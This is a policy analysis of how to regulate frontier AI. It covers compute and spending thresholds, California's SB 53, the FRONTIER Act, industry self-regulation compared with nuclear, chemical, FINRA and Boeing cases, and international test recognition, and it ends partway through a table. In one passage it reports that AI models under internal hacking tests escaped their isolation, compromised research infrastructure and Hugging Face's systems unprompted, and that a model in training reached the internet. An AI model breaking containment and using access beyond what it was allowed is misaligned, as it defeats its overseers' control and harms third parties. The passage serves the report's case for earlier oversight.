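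Google's and OpenAI's explanations showed that the pledges did not clearly define a release or a frontier model. SB 53 and the EU Code now set deadlines for reports on the models they cover, so a delay of several weeks could violate the law in California. Companies can still dispute whether a particular model is covered.

Voluntary frameworks have sometimes changed what companies do. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A week earlier, however, it had excluded some insider attacks from the security standard those safeguards had to meet. OpenAI's pause of its largest training run in August 2026 is stronger evidence because it had an obvious commercial cost. But the pause followed the Hugging Face breach, so public pressure may have mattered as much as the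 written threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its best-known promise, in place since 2023, to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It also said that it could not meet the strictest requirements without help from governments and other companies, that the science of evaluation had left the level of risk unclear, and that the political climate had turned against regulation. It replaced the promise with published safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outsiders would review.

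The argument about competitors is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew it as that disadvantage was growing. The company did at least announce and explain the change, which is better than quietly ignoring the old policy.

California's SB 53 lets a developer weaken its safety framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general can then enforce only the weaker version, because the law sets no minimum level of safety.

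## Which systems, developers and harms should be covered?

A developer that falls outside a law's definitions has no duties under it, so lawmakers have to decide which models or companies to cover, when checks should begin, which harms count and whom to exempt. Some of these decisions remain after a law passes. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, lists which companies to cover among the decisions California still faces in carrying out the law.

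### Training compute

According to Third Way, an American think tank, laws most commonly define frontier models by training compute, the number of computing operations a developer uses to train the model. The EU draws the line at 10²⁵ operations and California at 10²⁶, ten times as many. A common rule of thumb gives a rough total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters (mostly weights) on 15 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's.

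Compute is a useful measure because a developer knows it, at least roughly, before training begins. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why compute worked well as a measure when developers improved models mainly by making them bigger. Large training runs needed scarce chips and energy, which regulators could track, and the size of a run roughly predicted how capable the model would be. A rule based on compute also left small companies alone, because few of them could afford such a run.

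Training compute has since become a weaker guide to a model's ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons before it answers. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Reasoning models also do better when they have more time to think, which uses extra computing after training.

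Better training methods cause a similar problem. If they cut the necessary compute to a quarter, a model that once took 2 × 10²⁶ operations takes only 5 × 10²⁵ and falls below California's threshold with the same abilities. Cheaper chips have the opposite effect, bringing a growing number of ordinary models above a fixed threshold. An agency could keep adjusting the threshold, but it would need staff who can keep up with the technology.

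Even the method for counting training compute is open to dispute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases, such as failed runs that a developer restarts and computing used to generate training data. If two states count these differently, a model could qualify as a frontier model in only one of them. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting abandoned branches of training too, because a narrow count would let developers leave out much of their work.

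### Test scores and company size

A law could use test scores instead. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposes that an American standards body define frontier models by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which it would update perhaps every quarter. This would cover capable models even if they were trained with little compute. But nobody can score a model before it exists, and a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. To counter overfitting, in which developers tune models to known questions, Hassabis proposes that the body eventually write its own secret tests.

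OpenAI has asked for mandatory, "capability-based" national rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out the company's proposal to measure progress partly by perplexity, gives no figures for the thresholds. To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens. According to InfoCom's report on the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, which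 come from its internal code.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would cover companies rather than models. Their sample legal wording applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. They compare AI companies to banks, whose products can become dangerous overnight because of something the bank does. A drug rarely changes in this way after it leaves the factory. Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

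A company's spending also changes more slowly than its models do, and legislators can understand it without technical training. But a rule based on spending could miss a cheap model that is dangerous.

### One model under four rules

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Much of the text was generated by a competitor's larger model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train. This technique, called distillation, passes on some of the larger model's abilities with a fraction of the computation. The new model is as good at hacking as the best in the world but ordinary at everything else. The start-up has $200 million in revenue and spends $300 million a year on AI research.

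| Rule | How it could miss the model | How it could include the model |
|---|---|---|
| EU: 10²⁵ operations | The start-up's own training is below the line | The count includes the larger model, or the Commission designates the new one because of its abilities |
| California: 10²⁶ operations, plus $500 million in revenue for most duties | Both figures are too low | The count includes the larger model, and the start-up's revenue more than doubles |
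| Benchmark scores | An average across many subjects hides the hacking ability | Hacking has its own threshold |
| $1 billion a year in research spending | The start-up spends too little | A large developer makes the same model |

The Commission's power to designate individual models is the best safeguard here, but someone must first find out what the start-up's model can do. A spending rule combined with such a power would cover the large developers automatically and let regulators add an unusual small one. California's double test is narrower, since a developer escapes most duties if either its compute or its revenue is too low. Brookings also reports a concern that companies may stay just below the compute threshold or arrange their business to avoid the revenue threshold.

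### Before release or during training?

Hassabis's plan, like President Trump's voluntary review, focuses on release. Developers would share a frontier model up to 30 days beforehand, and once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before entering the American market. Testers can measure a finished model, whereas a model's abilities may still be changing during training. Release is also when the most people gain access. Testing only at this stage uses less of the testers' limited time and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets than testing repeatedly.

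The main evidence for starting earlier comes from 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities internally with reduced safeguards. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training reached the internet on 20 September. Models being trained or tested at Anthropic, Meta and Google also reached real systems that year.

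A release test would have come too late to prevent these intrusions, and a model the developer kept for research might never have had one. Such a test could have measured how well the models hacked, but not whether OpenAI's test environment could contain them. Checking that environment requires examining the company's networks and monitoring systems before the model runs.

The incidents don't prove that an outside check would have worked. OpenAI knew its own systems better than any outside tester and still missed the weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar incident during its own cyber tests, so rules for this stage should also cover outside testers' laboratories. Earlier oversight also requires more computing. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's wider monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to what the monitored models need to run.

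Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation on 30 November that would cover models well before their release. Developers would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends partly on how carefully developers train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed third parties would also carry out compulsory tests.

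Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to build its successors. According to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), the wait would give researchers more time for safety tests and security work. A checkpoint at this stage makes sense because a model with a hidden fault could pass it on to the models it helps to train. But the wait would slow development. At a company that finished a new model every six months, it would take up between a third and a half of each cycle, although the company could keep using older models. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days.

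Some critics think this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". Others would start by collecting information. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that would have few downsides even if the feared risks never appeared. They describe the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 that would require developers to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers would also have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

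Reporting on internal use is the easiest of these measures to defend. It would have applied to the July breach, and it doesn't require officials to predict what a half-trained model will be able to do. A power to stop training could prevent more harm, but officials would need much better evidence to use it well.

### Catastrophes or everyday harms?

Supporters of a narrow law want it to focus on mass casualties, major cyberattacks and loss of control. These harms may be irreversible, and few people know how to test for them. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, distinguishes regulating AI applications within a country, which is already under way, from regulating frontier development, where enforcement is much harder. On this view, a single law for both would give specialists in biological weapons and specialists in hiring bias the same vague instructions.

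Rules can also be too narrow. Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would have let the government block a release if the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates thought the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise it. An imminent risk would be hard to prove, because officials would have to show that a disaster was near before anyone had used the model. Amodei's November proposal would instead let the government block a model if its abilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

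Supporters of a broader law can point out that people already suffer from less dramatic failures. A fault that cost ten million customers $50 each would do $500 million of damage, half the $1 billion in Anthropic's draft. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes public fears ranging from extinction and cyberattacks to mass unemployment. A law that ignored jobs and discrimination could lose public support even if it dealt well with biological weapons.

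Several states already regulate everyday harms. Texas, for example, bans AI systems that cause discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. An earlier Texas bill, HB 1709, shows how broadly such rules can apply. It would have required a risk plan and an impact assessment for AI decisions that could materially affect someone's access to a job, loan or other service. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed both just to advertise a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees it.

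Different harms also need different checks. Discrimination in hiring depends on the employer's data and on how the employer uses the model's answers, so testing the model alone would reveal little. No safety test can show how many workers a company will replace. The case for including psychological harm to chatbot users in a frontier standard is stronger, because this harm can arise from the model's own behaviour and reach millions of people at once. Brundage and colleagues include it in their proposed audits for developers.

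### The cost to small developers

A fixed cost burdens small companies most. Suppose an audit costs $500,000, which is within Brundage and colleagues' estimated range for their lowest level of assurance. A company with $10 million in yearly revenue would spend 5 percent of it on the audit, while one with $10 billion would spend only 0.005 percent. The small company might have to do without several engineers to pay for it.

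Defenders of frontier rules reply that the thresholds already exempt such companies. At California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, the same audit would cost 0.1 percent of revenue. Legislators had raised the threshold from $100 million, where the audit would have cost 0.5 percent. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that the law also counts affiliated companies' revenue, so a developer can't avoid the rules just by splitting itself up.

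The exemption could still leave a dangerous model unchecked, as with the start-up that distilled a hacking model, because revenue reflects what a company can afford rather than how capable its model is. A well-funded laboratory with no products may have almost no revenue and still train one of the world's most capable models. Research spending would identify that laboratory more reliably.

A cheap first test could limit costs for small developers without exempting them completely. If automated tests for the worst dangers cost $20,000, the company with $10 million in revenue would pay 0.2 percent of that revenue. Only a worrying result would lead to a full audit, which a public body could pay for. But cheap tests can miss abilities that a patient expert would draw out.

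### Open-weight models and downstream users

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights so that anyone can download, run and retrain the model. Researchers can study such models directly, and small firms can adapt them without depending on a large supplier. Fist and colleagues mention a letter led by the chipmaker Nvidia that defends open weights as a contribution to open science. Some duties are also impossible to meet for these models, because a developer can't monitor how strangers use copies on their own computers or withdraw those copies after an accident.

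That loss of control is also the best argument for testing open-weight models before release. Anyone can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so testers should measure what it can do without safeguards and after further training. Hassabis would apply his tests to both open and closed models, but would exempt those below the frontier, including models from start-ups and universities. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI also wants international standards to cover open and closed models. Google and OpenAI sell access to closed models and would benefit if free competitors faced higher costs. Exempting less capable models would limit that advantage, because most open-weight models are well below the frontier.

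Downstream users include the hospital that buys a note-taking product and the software firm that built it on someone else's model. The case for exempting them is that they had no part in training the model and usually can't detect faults introduced during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that heavy duties on users would discourage them from adopting AI and trying new uses, the activities that produce much of a general-purpose technology's economic benefit.

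A complete exemption for downstream firms would go too far, because they can make a safe model dangerous by retraining it or giving it access to new tools. A fairer rule would make each company responsible for what it controls. The Appia Foundation plans to divide up the evidence in the same way. Similarly, for cybersecurity, OpenAI wants governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they control.

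Companies that supply computing power could also have duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed obligations on them, while SB 53 applies only to developers. If a developer doesn't tell the authorities about a very large training run, its computing supplier may be the only outsider that can see it.

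## Who should set and enforce the standards?

Once a law defines which developers it covers, someone has to write the detailed requirements, check that companies meet them and enforce them. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published plans for this in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, all three want outsiders to examine frontier models before release, but they disagree about whether the government should have the final say. OpenAI's Sam Altman centres his plan on an international forum, while the other two start with American institutions.

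### Five designs

| Design | Source of authority | Who pays | What a developer risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | Federal law | Not settled | A blocked or reversed release; fines tied to worldwide revenue |
| Industry-funded body under federal oversight | Agreement at first, then federal law | Mostly AI companies | Eventually, exclusion from the American market |
| Private body run by the laboratories | Agreement among its members | Not announced | Not announced |
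| Competing private regulators with government licences | A law that makes developers hire one | Developers, through fees | Penalties from its regulator or the government |
| Voluntary standards alone | Each company's consent | Each company | Lost customers and reputation |

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes an AI equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Anthropic previously supported only transparency laws, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take and early rules might have missed them. Amodei now thinks the dangers are clear enough for mandatory tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only for these risks, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism. Either an agency or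 licensed private organisations could run the tests. The rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

Hassabis prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). His July 2026 plan would give independent experts and open-source representatives seats on the board. Companies would pay most of the cost, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power. It would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories, and could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger grew.

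Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted a body with federal oversight too. Stan reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, and the companies went ahead without the government. In late September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce them. These details come from unnamed sources. OpenAI has publicly confirmed only that the work is under way.

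Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed competing private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed the target. The design depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. Car crashes are fairly easy to count, but for AI-assisted pandemics the government would need to identify lenient regulators before the harm occurred.

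Supporters of purely voluntary standards can point out that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, as Amodei acknowledges. Companies can correct a voluntary standard faster than Congress can amend a law. The White House Accord takes this approach, with outside auditors but no legal penalties. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter in which a coalition of civil-society organisations instead asked the Senate for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. More than 20 countries and the EU called in September for binding government oversight to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*.

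### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines a federal regulator with licensed private ones. Its lead House sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license IVOs, which are expert assessors like those in California's SB 813.

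The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office sets out three tiers of developer, with revenue and spending counted over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
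| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire an IVO to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

The yearly auditor mainly checks whether a developer followed its own framework, but the IVO must judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer can't soften it before the government sees it.

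The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer had failed to act. This rule would give the IVO a strong reason to report bad news even though the developer hires it. The rule might also encourage an IVO to list every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

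Under the bill's standard, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits but fears that it could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 percent, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. Current tests can't reliably distinguish between these two probabilities, so competing IVOs could reach opposite verdicts, and a developer would have a reason to hire the more optimistic one.

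An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, internal use or release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. Violations could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. That would answer Ball's complaint about unofficial licensing, at least for this kind of risk, because a developer would know who could stop its model and how to challenge the order in court.

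The most disputed part of the bill would stop states from setting their own catastrophic-risk transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for developers. It is aimed at laws in California, New York and Illinois. Rep. Obernolte's office says a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state rules. ARI's coalition wants states to remain free to go further than Congress. Anthropic (2026) accepts a narrow override of state laws in return for a strong federal law, but says compliance should not protect a company from liability under state law.

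In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control the House, and Frank Pallone is in line to lead the committee, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026). The bill's bipartisan support may help it survive the change.

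Senate negotiators have been working on a separate draft that includes a duty of care for AI companies and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. OpenAI has endorsed mandatory third-party reviews, CBS News reports in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

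American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. INPO sends teams of experienced operators to inspect each plant about every two years. It grades each plant, and chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, where a bad grade is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade makes insurance more expensive.

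Automatic emergency shutdowns, a common sign of trouble at a reactor, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The decline wasn't all due to INPO, because the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that nuclear companies cooperated because another serious accident at any plant might have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also made every operator contribute if the damages from an accident at any plant exceeded that plant's insurance. The limit on each operator's contribution was $5 million per reactor in 1979 and is now well over $100 million.

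INPO still needed government backing. It had repeatedly warned the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania about poor management, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the company's leaders in a letter to its board, and the company's top executives soon left.

The chemical industry had a similar motive after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Its main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and management codes, in the late 1980s. Companies had to commit to the programme to remain members, but in its first decade they largely assessed themselves, and the association expelled no members for falling short.

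Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of its size and industry. Members polluted more than non-members before joining and improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can benefit from the programme's reputation without improving.

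In later research, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried harder to account for which companies chose to join. They found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent but cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One plausible explanation is that an explosion damages the whole industry's reputation and the company's own property, while routine pollution attracts less attention. If so, an AI industry body may be better at preventing spectacular failures than at reducing harms that build up slowly.

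### FINRA and Boeing

FINRA has much more power over its members than a trade association. By law, nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must join, so expulsion usually ends a firm's business. FINRA oversees about 3,300 firms, makes rules with the SEC's approval, and can fine, suspend or bar brokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) notes that FINRA's public governors must outnumber those from the industry.

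A body's power to expel members protects customers only if the body uses it, and FINRA's record is uneven. A committee of its board found that FINRA had received credible warnings from at least five sources about Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, years before the scheme collapsed in 2009. The SEC also missed chances to stop the fraud. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 percent had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44 percent of that group found new ones in the industry within a year.

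In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA, the private body that regulates brokerages, from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body with legal power to keep a model off the market would probably also need the government to review its decisions before they took effect.

Boeing's case is a warning for supporters of an FAA for AI, because the FAA leaves much of its checking to manufacturers. An FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who acted on the agency's behalf. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. Key FAA officials did not know that Boeing had made the aircraft's new flight-control software much more powerful during development. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and the crashes killed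 346 people.

House investigators later found that 39 percent of the Boeing staff who answered a 2016 survey about this work had felt undue pressure. The FAA could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing's employees to tell it about any reasons to refuse. An AI agency with the power to block models but no testers of its own could have the same problem.

### Would self-regulation work for AI?

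AI companies have some of the same reasons to cooperate as nuclear operators, since a catastrophe at one company could bring severe restrictions on all of them. But nuclear operators mostly had regional monopolies, so they did not gain customers when another operator was disgraced, whereas a scandal at OpenAI could benefit Anthropic or Google. Lawmakers could strengthen the shared interest by making every frontier developer pay part of the damages from a catastrophe at any of them, as nuclear operators do. Each company would then have a financial reason to object to a competitor's carelessness.

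The Standards Authority would also need a regulator that could step in and a penalty that members could not escape by leaving. The version reported in September has neither, so it looks more like Responsible Care than INPO. Hassabis's plan would come closer to FINRA once companies had to pass the tests to sell in the United States. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could let a regulator step in, but only when a catastrophe was imminent, so a private body would still have little power over a member that was merely careless.

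### The capture argument

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. When Amodei published his plan, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance.

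High thresholds weaken this argument for now, as they do in California. If an IVO cost $5 million a year, that would be about 0.3 percent of the revenue of a company that barely qualified for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and smaller companies would not need one.

Technical details can favour large laboratories in subtler ways. Hassabis suggests that assessments check whether developers watermark AI-generated images and whether their models show their reasoning in readable text. There are good safety reasons for both ideas. But Google already has its own watermark, while the developer of an open-weight model can't stop users from removing one. Requiring readable reasoning could also rule out a competitor's model that reasons without words, even if it were safer in other ways.

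Companies can also use their influence to keep rules weak. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's federal proposal gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors it would rely on. If Congress overrode state laws before settling those details, state safeguards could disappear years before the federal replacement worked.

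AI laboratories' knowledge justifies consulting them on standards, and perhaps borrowing their engineers, but not giving them a vote on the pass mark. They have a strong argument that only they understand the technology well enough to write useful tests. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts at the National Security Agency and NIST, agree that expertise has become concentrated in private companies. The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a regulator knows much less than the manufacturer.

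Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work by function. Only neutral, non-industry funders would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Agreements would tie several years of company funding to model access, including unreleased models, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. Better careers and conflict-of-interest rules would help evaluators resist the pull of jobs at AI labs.

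Separate funding for the specifications is the most practical of these remedies, because writing them costs far less than testing large models. It goes further than the public majority on FINRA's board, which Nguyen and colleagues warn can weaken as public members develop their own conflicts of interest. Companies would still have some influence, because the tools they built would affect what evaluators could measure.

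### Updating the tests every quarter

FINRA's ordinary procedure for changing rules would be too slow for the quarterly test updates that Hassabis suggests. The SEC can take up to 240 days after publishing a proposed rule to decide on it. Some routine changes, however, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC then has 60 days to suspend them. An AI body could use a similar fast procedure for new test questions and require full approval for a new pass mark or a new category of risk.

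The FRONTIER Act leaves most rapid updates to IVOs. The Under Secretary would review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year, while each IVO would have to keep its own methods up to date. Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, argues that this avoids fixing one test method in law. The drawback is less certainty, since two developers with equally capable models could face different tests.

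The bill is less flexible about whom it covers. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better training methods let developers build dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those developers.

Quarterly updates could also be unfair to developers. A company that began a six-month training run in January might find that the tests had changed twice by July. The body could reduce this problem by announcing the abilities it will measure and the pass mark well in advance, and keeping only the questions secret. It could also apply the version of the test in force when the developer submits its model. Each new test could be tried for a quarter before the results counted, to see whether separate laboratories reached the same verdict. During that quarter a dangerous model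 might pass the old test, so the government would still need an emergency power to stop it.

Companies and the public are more likely to accept frequent changes if the body is open about how uncertain its results are. Nguyen and colleagues want it to state that early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. They also want it to certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one date. A duty to monitor agents can stay in force for years while engineers replace the tests every few months.

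## When can one country rely on another's tests?

A developer that sells one model in thirty countries could face thirty national tests, each with its own questions and pass mark. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results or certificates issued in another, so the developer doesn't have to repeat the tests. Makers of electrical goods have relied on it for decades. Frontier AI has no equivalent yet, although government institutes have begun to test models together.

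### How a hair dryer crosses borders

IECEE, part of the IEC, runs the best-known scheme for electrical products. IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates* describes the ideal as "one product, one test, one mark, where applicable".

Suppose a Korean company wants to sell a hair dryer in Germany and Australia. It applies to a certifier in Korea, whose laboratory tests samples against the IEC standard and any extra requirements the two countries have declared. The certifier checks the laboratory's report and issues a certificate. The company sends the report and certificate to certifiers in Germany and Australia, which review them and grant their national marks, normally without testing the dryer again. IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019) allows 15 working days for this last step.

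The German certifier accepts the Korean report because other members have assessed the Korean laboratory's competence. A comparison published by IECEx, a sister scheme for equipment used in explosive atmospheres, lists ISO/IEC standards for judging laboratories and certifiers, and another for peer assessment. IECEE's 2019 membership included the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine, so members don't need friendly relations between their governments to trust each other's tests.

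Recognition is rarely complete. BSI, a British certifier, warns that even countries in the scheme can have additional requirements. Agreements between governments can also break down. The United States and the EU agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's assessment bodies for several kinds of product, but the EU suspended the part on electrical safety in 2003 after a dispute over OSHA's approval of European bodies.

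### What AI would need

| Condition | Electrical products | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed test methods | An IEC standard for each type of product | First shared guidance from government institutes; methods for the gravest dangers still in draft |
| Comparable results | Laboratories follow the same procedure on similar samples | Three institutes' scores for one model differed by up to nine points |
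| Trust in the tester | Peer assessment against ISO/IEC standards | Joint exercises that compare methods but do not assess competence |
| A way to share sensitive findings | Rarely needed | Advice on what to withhold, and confidential agreements with developers |

Sharing findings may be the hardest condition to meet. A report that a hair dryer failed its immersion test doesn't help anyone cause harm, but a report on how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could itself be dangerous. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly but withhold hazardous test questions and details of successful attacks, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A foreign regulator would then see the conclusion without some of the evidence for it.

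Close allies could pass the rest through intelligence channels. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, writes in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that the institute's partnership with the US government builds on the Five Eyes intelligence network. He can even imagine warning China about a model that could help build a biological weapon. A warning is easier to share than a full test report because it doesn't have to include details of how to reproduce the danger.

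### Three joint tests

The institutes' network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the British government release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* from DSIT.

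| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in many subjects | 14 for the questions in many subjects |
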